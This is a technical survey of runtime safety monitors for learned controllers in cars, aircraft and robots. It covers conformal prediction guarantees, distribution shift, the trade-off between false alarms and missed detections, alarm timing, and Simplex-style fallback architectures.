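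Intervals that are wide enough protect against wrong probabilities, but not against a missing state. When Skurka and colleagues removed variables from the Snakes and Ladders model, their monitor underestimated the risk for some sequences, although less often than the ordinary model did.

Sometimes a car reports a sequence of readings that the model rules out. The winter-road model, for example, never allows two dry stretches in a row, so if a car reports "dry, dry", the model is wrong. Van der Maas and Junges classify such impossible sequences as safe and call this an arbitrary design decision. For a real car, an alarm would be better, because the risk calculation no longer has any basis.

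## Statistical guarantees from held-out runs

Conformal prediction measures a predictor's errors on runs kept out of training and uses them to compute an error bound that holds with a chosen probability on a new run. Unlike a monitor based on a hidden Markov model, it doesn't need a correct model of the system, and the predictor can be any neural network. If the predictor is inaccurate, the bound is loose but still valid, provided that the new run comes from the same conditions as the held-out ones.

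### Split conformal prediction

The usual version, split conformal prediction, divides the recorded runs into a training set and a calibration set. Suppose an engineer has trained a network to predict the smallest margin by which the following car's gap will exceed its 5-metre limit over the next three seconds. The engineer has 99 calibration runs and accepts a 10% chance of error.

1. For each calibration run, subtract the true margin from the predicted one. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
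2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest error as the bound $C$.
4. On a new run, subtract $C$ from the network's prediction.

If $C$ is 1.5 metres and the network predicts a margin of 4 metres, the monitor reports a margin of at least 2.5 metres. If the network predicts 1 metre, the lower limit is −0.5 metres, so the monitor can't rule out a violation and raises an alarm.

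The new run's error and the 99 calibration errors make 100 numbers in total. If nothing sets the new run apart from the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 90th smallest calibration error only if it is among the ten largest of the 100, which has a probability of 10%. This argument requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

For $K$ calibration runs and an error level $\delta$, the bound is the $p$-th smallest error, where

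$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. If $p$ is larger than $K$, there is no finite bound. A 5% level therefore needs at least 19 runs, a 1% level 99 and a 0.1% level 999. A monitor described in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses exactly 19 successful runs at the 5% level, so its alarm threshold is the largest of 19 scores, and one odd run can determine it.

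The "+1" in the formula matters most when there are few runs. With 20 runs at the 5% level, the formula selects the largest error, which a new run exceeds with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. Without the "+1", it would select the second-largest, which a new run exceeds with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out this correction for its robot monitor, so it calls the resulting error level approximate.

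The 10% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 independent runs, the finished monitor's true error rate varies around 10% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a particular monitor could easily have a rate of 7% or 13%. With 999 runs, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) cites this variation to explain why a robot monitor's measured false-alarm rates did not match the target exactly.

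### Exchangeability

The argument about ranks relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. The assumption fails if the calibration runs were in summer and the new run is in winter, or if engineers retrain the controller after calibration.

Engineers often calibrate monitors for robot arms on tasks the robot has practised and then use them on new tasks, where the exchangeability assumption may not hold. According to *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), it holds "approximately" because successful runs produced similar scores on old and new tasks. That is useful evidence, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover the new tasks.

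Exchangeability allows some dependence between new cases. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) consider calibrating on short snippets from many different drives and testing on several snippets from one drive. Each test snippet is exchangeable with the calibration set, so the error level applies to each. But the errors may cluster, for example if low sun affects the whole drive. Luo and colleagues argue that clustering hardly matters to a single driver, who rarely faces more than one near-collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. On two real driving datasets, they found no strong correlation between missed warnings.

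A guarantee for one moment doesn't cover a monitor that repeats its check throughout a run. If each of 200 checks has a 10% chance of error, the chance of at least one error can be anywhere from 10% to 100%. To cover the whole run, an engineer can score each calibration run by its largest error at any step. A bound computed from these scores holds at every step of a new run with 90% probability, but it is much looser than a bound for one moment.

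### Direct and indirect prediction of robustness

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to any STL formula with finite time bounds. A neural network predicts the system's future states from the readings so far. The monitor must then turn this prediction into a lower bound on the formula's robustness, the margin by which the run will satisfy it.

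The direct method calculates the robustness $\rho(\hat{x})$ of the predicted run $\hat{x}$ and calibrates the error $\rho(\hat{x}) - \rho(x)$, where $x$ is the actual run. The car example above used this method. The monitor certifies the run as safe if $\rho(\hat{x}) > C$. A new formula requires a new $C$, which engineers can calculate from the same calibration runs without retraining the network.

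The indirect method calibrates the predicted states instead. For each future step, it finds a radius around the predicted state within which the true state should lie, then calculates the formula's robustness for the worst states within those radii. This shows engineers which predicate might fail and when, whereas the direct method gives only one number for the whole formula.

This information requires many calibration runs, because for all $H$ radii to hold together with probability $1-\delta$, the method allows each one an error level of only $\delta/H$. In a test with a simulated F-16, the aircraft had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. With $\delta = 5\%$, each step had an error level of 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The team had 5,680, and even then the formula for $p$ selects the largest of the 5,680 errors at every step, whereas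 the direct method used the 5,397th smallest.

The direct bound held in 96 of 100 test flights, close to the 95% target, and neither method certified a flight that then broke the rule. In a driving simulator, the team tested two learned lane-keeping controllers on two formulas each, with 200 calibration runs per controller. Across these four tests, the direct bound held in 95, 95, 98 and 92 of 100 drives, and zero to two certified drives per test broke the rule. These counts don't measure false alarms, because a monitor that never certified anything would also pass. The monitors also made only one prediction per run, at a fixed moment.

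In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) found a more efficient indirect method. They divide the error at each step by the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs, and use the highest of these ratios as the run's only score. A single bound then covers the whole horizon, so there is no need to divide $\delta$ by $H$.

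### When conditions change after calibration

Zhao and colleagues mainly aimed to keep the guarantee when the deployed system behaves differently from the simulator used for calibration. Their method requires a limit $\epsilon$ on the difference. One suitable measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities in the two settings. If no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between the road and the simulator, the distance is at most 0.05.

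For this measure, the correction amounts to

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\epsilon) \rceil.$$

With 99 calibration runs, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. If $\epsilon = 0.09$, the bound is the largest of the 99 errors. Once $\epsilon$ reaches $\delta$, no amount of calibration data gives a finite bound, because the change in conditions could account for the entire failure probability that the guarantee allows.

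In a simple test, the team added random noise to one simulated F-16 flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for deployment. They estimated $\epsilon$ at 0.142 and aimed for a bound that holds 80% of the time. The direct method reached this target only with the correction. The indirect methods reached it even without the correction because they are more conservative.

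A small shift can produce a large total variation distance. In a second test, a simulated robot arm picked up a box that started somewhere within a square 20 centimetres wide, and the square was then shifted by 1 centimetre in each of two directions. The old and new squares overlap by about 90%, so the distance between the two settings is almost 0.1. A 95% guarantee would be impossible with that value of $\epsilon$. But the bound depends only on the distribution of prediction errors, which changed less. For the direct method, the team estimated a distance of 0.051 between the old and new error distributions.

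Zhao and colleagues made that estimate from 800 runs in the new setting, but only to check their method. An engineer with 800 runs from the real system could calibrate on them directly. In practice, they suggest treating $\epsilon$ as a tuning parameter, so the guarantee depends on how well someone guesses the size of the shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends the approach to rules about space as well as time, and still requires a limit on the shift.

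### Futures with several distinct outcomes

A single bound can be valid but of little use. Suppose a car approaches a junction where it may go straight or turn left, but a right turn would take it the wrong way down a one-way street. Its robustness will be clearly positive or clearly negative, depending on the turn. An interval that covers 90% of the possible values has to include both positive and negative values, so it doesn't help anyone choose a turn.

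In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) calculate a separate interval for each manoeuvre. A diffusion model generates many possible futures from the current state, and a classifier sorts them by manoeuvre. Within each group, the method takes the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of robustness. Conformal prediction then widens or narrows that range using only calibration runs with the same manoeuvre. The 90% guarantee therefore applies to right turns on their own, and accurate predictions for other manoeuvres can't make up for poor ones for right turns.

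For the one-way rule, the separate intervals had a combined width of 7.4, compared with 15.4 for a single interval. The method doesn't help when all manoeuvres have similar robustness, as with a rule about the distance to another car, where the combined width rose from 10.0 to 11.9. Coverage for one manoeuvre in that test was 86.6%, although Cairoli and colleagues describe the 90% target as met throughout.

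Calibrating separately for each manoeuvre requires enough examples of each one. In a test with an agent crossing a room full of obstacles, two of the four routes seldom occurred, and the method sometimes returned infinitely wide intervals, which are valid but don't indicate whether a rare route is safe.

### One calibration for a family of formulas

The methods so far assume that the monitor has access to the system's state up to the present. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) give the monitor only images, from which it has to estimate whether the recent past satisfied a rule. The rule may change after training.

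The rules use seven predicates, such as the clearance to other road users. A rule can require a predicate to have held at every step of a recent window, or at least once in it. There are five windows, the longest covering the current step and the 16 before it. This gives 7 × 2 × 5 = 70 basic formulas, which users can combine freely with "and" and "or".

One calibration can cover all these combinations because "and" takes a minimum and "or" takes a maximum. If the monitor's lower limits for the 70 basic values are all correct, taking the minimum or maximum of any of them gives a correct lower limit for the combined formula. The score for a calibration run is therefore the largest overestimate among the 70 values, after dividing each overestimate by a scaling factor. With 90% probability, the resulting limits are correct for every formula in the family at once.

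The team compared two monitors, which apply the bound at different points:

- The rolling monitor estimates the seven current margins, stores the estimates, and subtracts the error bound from each before taking a minimum or maximum over time.
- The semantic monitor estimates the 70 basic values directly and subtracts the error bound afterwards.

For the property "always over the last 17 steps", the rolling monitor needs a bound that covers the largest of 17 separate errors. The semantic monitor has only one error to bound, but its network must learn a harder quantity.

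The first test used 64 by 64 pixel overhead images of a simulated robot crossing the paths of three pedestrians, with 1,000 calibration runs and 500 test runs. For a rule covering the current step and the one before it, the rolling monitor had a smaller bound (0.21) than the semantic monitor (0.33). With the longest window, the rolling monitor's bound grew to 2.25, while the semantic monitor's was 0.56. The robot was safe at almost every step. With the longest window, the semantic monitor certified 87.4% of steps as safe, compared with 60.0% for the rolling monitor.

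The second test used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 1,066 calibration scenes and 567 test scenes of 8.8 seconds each. The semantic monitor's bound for the same predicate was smaller at every window length. The team drew simple bird's-eye images from the recorded positions and used these, not camera footage, as the monitor's input, which avoids most of the difficulty of perception.

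The published figures also come from a separate bound for each formula, calculated from stored errors without new data or training. They therefore don't measure how loose the single bound for the whole family would be.

### What a 90% guarantee leaves open

For one Waymo requirement, the road users were safe at 96% of the steps. The table compares the two monitors under two guarantees, one for a randomly chosen step of each scene and one for all steps of a scene together. The last column is calculated from the published figures and counts every step without a certificate as an alarm.

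| Monitor and guarantee | Steps certified safe | Unsafe steps certified safe (missed detections) | Safe steps not certified (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic, random step | 85.0% | 31.9% | about 13% |
| Rolling, random step | 71.9% | 10.4% | about 26% |
| Semantic, whole scene | 52.0% | 0% | about 46% |
| Rolling, whole scene | 46.1% | 0% | about 52% |

With the guarantee for a random step, 98.5% of the semantic monitor's certificates were correct, but it also certified almost a third of the unsafe steps as safe. Of every 10,000 steps, about 9,600 were safe and 400 unsafe. The monitor certified 8,500 steps, and about 128 of those (1.5%) were unsafe, which is 32% of all the unsafe steps.

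The guarantee permits this. It limits how often the bound fails across all steps, safe and unsafe together, so up to 1,000 of the 10,000 bounds may be wrong. Since only 400 steps were unsafe, the monitor could have certified every one of them and still met its guarantee. In general, if a share $\pi$ of steps is unsafe, a guarantee at error level $\delta$ only implies

$$\text{missed-detection rate} \le \frac{\delta}{\pi}.$$

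Here the limit on the fraction of unsafe steps missed is 0.1/0.04 = 2.5, which is uninformative because a fraction can't exceed 1. For another Waymo requirement, 38% of steps were unsafe, so the same guarantee limited missed detections to 26% of unsafe steps. The semantic monitor missed 7.4% of them, and the rolling monitor missed 1.4%.

The same caution applies to Lindemann and colleagues' certificates. Their theorem limits the share of all runs that are both certified and unsafe, but not the share of unsafe runs that the monitor certifies.

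An engineer who knows $\pi$ can choose a stricter error level. To keep missed detections below 10% when 4% of steps are unsafe, $\delta$ must be 0.4%, which requires at least 249 calibration runs. The 1,066 Waymo scenes would be enough, but the bound would equal the fourth-largest error among them, and many more safe steps would lose their certificates.

The whole-scene guarantee removed all the missed detections in this test, but the semantic monitor raised false alarms at almost half of the safe steps. The guarantee doesn't ensure zero missed detections in general, because the bound may fail in 10% of scenes, and those could include the dangerous ones. A combination of three requirements held at 34% of steps, but neither monitor certified a meaningful share of steps for it under this guarantee.

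Hoxha and colleagues also report that the semantic monitor certified 77% of steps for a lane-change rule with no wrong certificates. But nearly every step in the test data satisfied that rule, so almost no certificate could have been wrong.

### Calibrating on safe or unsafe runs alone

To limit missed detections directly, engineers can calibrate on unsafe runs alone. Suppose they have 99 unsafe runs of the following car, each with the margin the network predicted beforehand. They set the alarm threshold at the 90th smallest prediction, say 2.5 metres. A new unsafe run has a 10% chance of a prediction above 2.5 metres, so the monitor misses at most 10% of unsafe runs on average, however rare such runs are.

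Luo and colleagues developed this approach for driver warnings and robot grasping. Limiting missed dangers to 5% requires at least 19 unsafe examples, and they recommend about 30 to avoid excessive false alarms. They prove that if a monitor uses only a new score's rank among the scores of $T$ unsafe examples and misses at most a share $\epsilon$ of dangers, its false-alarm rate must be at least $1-(1+T)\epsilon$. With nine examples and a 5% limit, that minimum is 50%. In the driving tests, miss rates stayed within the 5% limit and false alarms were rare.

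They contrast their 30 examples with a standard analysis that would need about 600 at 95% confidence. This comparison exaggerates the reduction in examples. If a fixed monitor detects all of 59 independent unsafe runs, its missed-detection rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. This guarantee is also stronger than the conformal one, which holds only on average over calibration sets.

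The unsafe runs can also come from a simulator. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, simulated an aircraft with uncertain parameters until they had 50 runs in which the sideways acceleration exceeded its limit. Their monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and checks whether the predicted state is closer to past unsafe states than to safe ones. Across ten calibration sets and 500 test runs, the share of violations without a timely warning stayed below the chosen bound. An alternative that applied the known acceleration limit to the predicted state raised fewer false alarms, so the formula worked better than the learned comparison for a danger that engineers could write as a formula. The guarantee holds for a real aircraft only if the simulator's parameters vary in the same way as those of real aircraft.

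Monitors can use the same calibration to block actions. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a robot's predictor on actions that caused spills, which limits the probability of accepting such an action. Kapoor and colleagues chose their threshold for recognising a concept in images on the same principle, using frames that show the concept instead of unsafe runs.

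Most detectors for robot arms are instead calibrated on successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes the simplest version, which takes the highest alarm score from each successful run and uses those scores to set a threshold so that, on average, at most 10% of new successful runs trigger an alarm at any point. Xu and colleagues obtain the same kind of limit with a threshold that changes during the task.

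This calibration doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch. A detector that outputs random numbers would meet its false-alarm limit and miss most failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* adds that the limit isn't guaranteed for successful runs under unfamiliar conditions, and that no method could provide either guarantee without failure data or assumptions about the new conditions.

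With both safe and unsafe runs, an engineer can check whether one threshold meets the two limits. Suppose meeting the limit for unsafe runs requires an alarm at every predicted margin up to 2.5 metres. In the safe runs, the tenth-smallest prediction is 3 metres, so alarms below 3 metres affect at most 10% of safe runs. Any threshold between 2.5 and 3 metres satisfies both limits. If the tenth-smallest safe prediction is only 1.5 metres, no threshold does, and the engineer must find a better predictor or give up one of the limits.

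## False alarms, missed detections and time to react

If no threshold keeps both false alarms and missed detections within their limits, and no better predictor is available, the engineer has to decide how many false alarms to accept to prevent one missed detection. That depends on how serious each error is and how rare dangerous situations are. It also depends on how quickly the fallback can act, because an alarm prevents harm only if there is still time to respond.

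### Choosing a threshold by cost

Suppose a monitor's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in safe runs and on 3 in dangerous ones. With an alarm threshold of 2, the monitor raises false alarms in 2.3% of safe runs and misses 15.9% of dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold to 1 swaps these two rates. Reducing both requires a score that separates safe runs from dangerous ones more clearly. If the scores of dangerous runs centred on 4 instead, a threshold of 2 would make both rates 2.3%.

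The rule for the truck that might be carrying pipes applies to alarms in general. Let $p$ be the probability of danger, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a missed detection. If the fallback always prevents the harm and a correct alarm costs nothing, raising an alarm is the cheaper choice when $(1-p)\,C_F < p\,C_M$, or

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a missed detection is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm as soon as the probability of danger exceeds 1%.

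The rule requires a real probability, and a network's output often isn't one. Suppose one run in 1,000 is dangerous, but the engineers trained the network on equal numbers of safe and dangerous runs. An output of 0.9 means the odds of danger are 9 to 1 in the training data. On the road, there are 999 safe runs for every dangerous one, so the odds are 9 to 999 and the probability of danger is about 0.9%, just below the 1% threshold.

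### Rare dangers

Suppose a monitor misses 2% of dangerous runs and raises false alarms in 1% of safe ones, and one run in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 runs, it would detect 98 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise 999 false alarms in the 99,900 safe ones. Only 98 of its 1,097 alarms, or about 9%, would be correct.

This monitor may still be well worth having. Let one unit be the cost of a false alarm. At a cost ratio of 99, the 100 dangers would cost 9,900 units without a monitor. With the monitor, the two misses cost 198 units and the false alarms 999, for a total of 1,197. The monitor reduces the total cost as long as a missed detection costs more than about ten times as much as a false alarm.

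The calculation assumes that every alarm leads to a response. A fallback controller will respond every time, but a human operator may start to ignore alarms after finding that ten out of eleven are false. The effective rate of missed detections would then be much higher than 2%.

Accuracy does not show any of this, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of these runs. Accuracy was misleading in the same way for the classifiers that labelled every car-following run safe.

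### Errors that accumulate during a run

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would disturb about a fifth of the short emergency-braking runs and a larger share of longer ones. Over 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. A controller that acts 20 times a second takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds. Keeping the chance below 1% over those 50 seconds would require a rate of about 0.001% per step.

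One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for two alarms in a row. If errors are independent, this cuts the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 steps from 63% to about 0.1%, but it delays detection by one step. If the errors have a lasting cause, such as low sun, waiting for a second alarm helps little.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* describes a method that limits false alarms over a whole run without assuming independent errors. It applies to systems with random disturbances, where a valid barrier certificate $B$ is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The monitor tests the last condition by betting against it. It starts with a stake of 1 and at each step multiplies the stake by $1 + \lambda\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in $B$ and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet,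 kept small enough that the stake cannot go negative. The monitor raises an alarm if the stake reaches $1/\alpha$. If the certificate is valid, the stake does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability of a false alarm at any point in the run is at most $\alpha$.

A stricter limit on false alarms delays detection. Suppose the certificate has become invalid, and $B$ starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.02 at every step. With $\lambda = 5$, the stake grows by 10% per step. For $\alpha = 5\%$, it must reach 20, which takes 32 steps, and $B$ is then 0.74. For $\alpha = 1\%$, it must reach 100, which takes 49 steps. By then $B$ is 1.08, so the system may already be unsafe. The method also has a setting that makes early alarms easier to trigger, but it raises the bound on false alarms.

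The monitor, combined with a predefined intervention, reduced unsafe runs by a robot that follows written instructions. It took 0.43 milliseconds per step. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) aims for a similar guarantee that covers all of a monitor's sampling times together. In both cases the theorem limits false alarms, but only experiments can show how many invalid certificates the monitor detects and how soon.

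### What counts as one error

The same alarms can produce very different error rates, depending on what the evaluator counts. Suppose an evaluator tests a monitor on ten recorded drives with 20 steps per second. Nine are safe and last 1,000 steps each. In the tenth, the car violates its rule at step 800 and the recording ends. The evaluator labels a step dangerous if the violation follows within 200 steps. The monitor raises an alarm at steps 700 to 704 of the tenth drive, and at a single step in each of three safe drives.

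| Unit | Missed detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 195 of 200 (97.5%) | 3 of 9,600 (0.03%) |
| Window of 100 steps | 1 of 2 (50%) | 3 of 96 (3.1%) |
| Whole run | 0 of 1 (0%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |

The monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate are both very low when counted by step. When counted by run, it detects every violation but also raises false alarms in a third of the safe drives. The count by run is closer to what a passenger would notice if each alarm stopped the car.

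Many evaluators count a violation as detected if there is at least one alarm within a tolerance window, a stretch of time before the violation. With a window of 200 steps, the alarm at step 700 detects the violation, and the lack of alarms at the other dangerous steps doesn't matter. With a window of 50 steps, the same alarm is too early, so it counts as a false alarm and the violation counts as a missed detection.

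The reaction time is the time from the first correct alarm to the violation that follows if nobody intervenes. Here it is 100 steps, or 5 seconds. An average reaction time means little without the rate of missed detections, because it usually leaves out violations that had no alarm. A monitor that detects only slow, obvious dangers can therefore have a long average reaction time.

Evaluators differ on whether to count an alarm as false when the risk was high but no violation followed. Van der Maas and Junges count it as correct.

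Scores computed per run can also reflect elapsed time, as the clock test showed for FIPER. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found the same with a simple monitor for robot arms that measures how long the gripper has gone without making progress. Its ROC-AUC was 97.9% over whole runs but 63.7% with its early scores alone.

### Alarms that come too late

A correct alarm can come too late to prevent the violation. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that slow it by 8 m/s², needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers another 10 metres first. The alarm therefore has to come at least 35 metres from the obstacle, which is 1.75 seconds before the car would reach it without braking. An alarm at 20 metres gives one second and counts as a detection, but the car still hits the obstacle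 at about 15 metres per second.

Late alarms also raise the probability of danger at which an alarm is worth raising. If the fallback prevents the harm in only a fraction $e$ of dangerous cases, this threshold becomes $C_F/(C_F + e\,C_M)$. When $C_M$ is 99 times $C_F$ and the fallback works half the time, the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. If the fallback can no longer help, $e$ is zero and the alarm isn't worth raising, even when the danger is certain.

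Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured when it becomes too late for a robot arm to recover from a failing run. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the robot model at regular intervals, restarted from each saved moment several times, and called a moment recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. One response to an alarm was a script that freezes the arm, releases any object it is gripping, and backs the arm away before the robot model resumes. With this script, 33 of 66 failed runs contained a recoverable moment. The last such moment came at step 64 of 220 in the median run, while the progress monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average in the failures it detected.

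If the robot carried on, only 14 of the 66 failed runs had a recoverable moment. But for a robot weakened with added noise, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43. The monitors' alarms were late partly because recovery often becomes impossible early. An alarm at a random time would also have come after the last recoverable moment in about 73% of recoverable failures.

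How often the monitor checks also matters. In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) set out two properties to prove. The monitor must sample often enough that no dangerous state goes unnoticed between checks, and the fallback must restore a low level of risk within a fixed time. They also express safety margins as a number of checks. In their car-following example, the lowest risk level requires a gap large enough for a car that takes three sampling intervals to react, so the monitor can be wrong twice in a row before the gap is too small. If it missed a danger in 2% of checks, the probability of three misses in a row would be 0.0008%, but again only if the errors were independent.

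A longer prediction horizon gives more time to react but usually makes predictions less accurate. Suppose the gap to the car ahead is 12 metres and closing at 2 metres per second, and the cars' relative acceleration can be anything from −1 to 1 m/s². After $t$ seconds the gap is $12 - 2t$ metres, plus or minus up to $t^2/2$. One second ahead, it is between 9.5 and 10.5 metres. Three seconds ahead, it is between 1.5 and 10.5 metres, so a monitor that must not miss a gap of 5 metres or less has to raise an alarm, although many of these drives will end safely. With a fixed threshold on risk, a longer horizon can add alarms but never remove them, because the probability of a violation within three seconds is never lower than the probability within one. Accuracy doesn't always fall with a longer horizon, however. The formulas that Nesterini and colleagues mined did about as well 150 steps before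 the end of a run as they did 100 steps before it.

The monitor in Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) checks during operation whether a learned certificate meets its conditions throughout a region ahead of the system, so it can raise an alarm before the system reaches a part of the region where those conditions fail. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller.

### The Simplex architecture

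The usual way to act on an alarm is the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues introduced in 1998 for upgrading control software on a running system. It has an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a simpler baseline controller proved safe, and a decision module that chooses between them. In a car, the advanced controller might be a neural network and the baseline a program that brakes in its lane.

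The baseline controller is safe only from certain states, called its recoverable region, so the decision module has to switch to it before any violation, while the car is still inside that region. Before each step, the module checks whether the advanced controller's next command could take the car out of the region. If so, the baseline takes over. The smaller the region that engineers manage to prove safe, the more often the module interrupts the advanced controller unnecessarily.

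Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, allow the advanced controller to leave the region if a simulation shows that the system can return. At each step the controller proposes a sequence of future commands, and the module simulates them with a model of the system and an automaton compiled from the specification. If the simulated system returns to the region without violating the specification, the module applies the first command and stores the rest. Otherwise, it carries out the sequence stored one step earlier, which it has already checked, and then leaves the baseline in control. The system therefore always has a safe plan in memory when an alarm comes. False alarms are still possible, because a good controller may need longer to return than the simulation covers.

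Proving the baseline controller safe in advance can be as hard as proving the advanced one safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace this proof with checks during operation, so the baseline can be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

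In the original architecture, the baseline stays in control after a switch, so one false alarm shuts out the advanced controller for the rest of the mission. The Neural Simplex Architecture (Phan et al., 2020) returns control to a neural controller once the danger has passed. It also retrains the network while the baseline is in control, to make the same mistake less likely. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also has the decision module handle the switch back.

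Switching back to the learned controller too soon can make control alternate between it and the safe action. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* describes a supervisor for a lunar robot that holds the safe action for at least two seconds or until the robot is stable. Its checks take less than half a millisecond in 99% of control cycles, so a false alarm can keep the robot in the safe action for thousands of times longer than the check that caused it.

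### When the fallback cannot rely on the camera

Simplex is harder to apply when the learned component is the perception system, because a perception failure leaves the fallback without the state it needs. A drone that loses its vision can land, but not on a busy road. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, therefore plan the fallback before perception fails. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly plans a short sequence of commands, applies the first one and plans again.

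Their controller computes two plans at every step: one that pursues the task using the camera's estimates, and a fallback that leads to a recovery set, where the system can stay safe using only its reliable sensors. Both plans must begin with the same command, so if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the rest of the fallback plan is still available. In a simulation, a drone that had to cross a road slowed down in front of it until it found a fallback plan that would let it land on the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after losing its vision came down on the road.

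The guarantee holds as long as the perception error stays within a chosen limit until the alarm. A perception fault is an error above that limit, and a missed detection is a run in which the monitor raises no alarm before or at the first fault. Sinha and colleagues calibrate the alarm threshold on the first fault of each calibration run that has one. With $n$ such faults and a chosen error level $\delta$, they prove that

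$$P(\text{missed detection} \mid \text{fault}) \;\le\; \delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + D,$$

where $D$ is the total variation distance between the faults seen in calibration and those that occur in use. With 39 faults and $\delta = 2.5\%$, the first two terms add up to 5%. $D$ is zero if the conditions don't change and the same controller collected the calibration data, with a supervisor that could see the true errors and triggered the fallback in time.

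The method adapts Luo and colleagues' calibration on unsafe examples, so the bound holds no matter how rare faults are but does not limit false alarms. Considering only the first fault also keeps errors from accumulating over time.

The method was tested on a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 metres of the runway's centreline. The perception network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but some test runs included rain, snow or darkness. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error to decide when to trigger the fallback, which was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, the missed-detection rate in 900 test runs stayed below the bound at every setting. At a bound of 5%, the monitor almost never stopped an aircraft that had no perception fault.

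At a bound of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Just over 80% of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise have left it, and the rest would have finished their runs safely. The published false-alarm rate omits nearly all of these unnecessary stops because it counts a stop as false only if no perception fault occurred. The method also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm.

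### Run-time assurance for a taxiing aircraft

In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), a team led by Darren Cofer at Collins Aerospace demonstrated safeguards for a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centreline from camera images. They wrote that current methods can't certify such a network for use in aircraft, so they surrounded it with monitors and a safety architecture based on ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for keeping complex functions within safe bounds.

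Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a system meant to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and to minimise unnecessary stops. The first aim in effect limits missed detections, and the second limits false alarms. The team used several monitors, all based on conventional algorithms that engineers can verify. Some check the network's outputs for impossible or inconsistent values, while others check the aircraft's actual position.

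Combining monitors still involves a trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. If two monitors each miss 2% of dangers and have a false-alarm rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, acting on an alarm from either one reduces missed detections to 0.04% but raises false alarms to almost 2%. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but raises missed detections. Combining different types of monitor helps mainly because their errors are less likely to coincide.

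The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe when the team simulated a defect in the learned component. This test shows that the parts work together, but it can't show how often the system would miss a real defect. In its slides, the team also questions whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. Braking is an obvious backup on a runway, but an aircraft in the air can't simply stop.

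### From error rates to the risk of failure

Al-Eryani describes a 2026 result by Kaczmarek that uses a monitor's measured performance to bound the probability that the whole system fails within a finite period. The analysis treats the monitor as an unreliable sensor whose missed-detection rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of delays are known.

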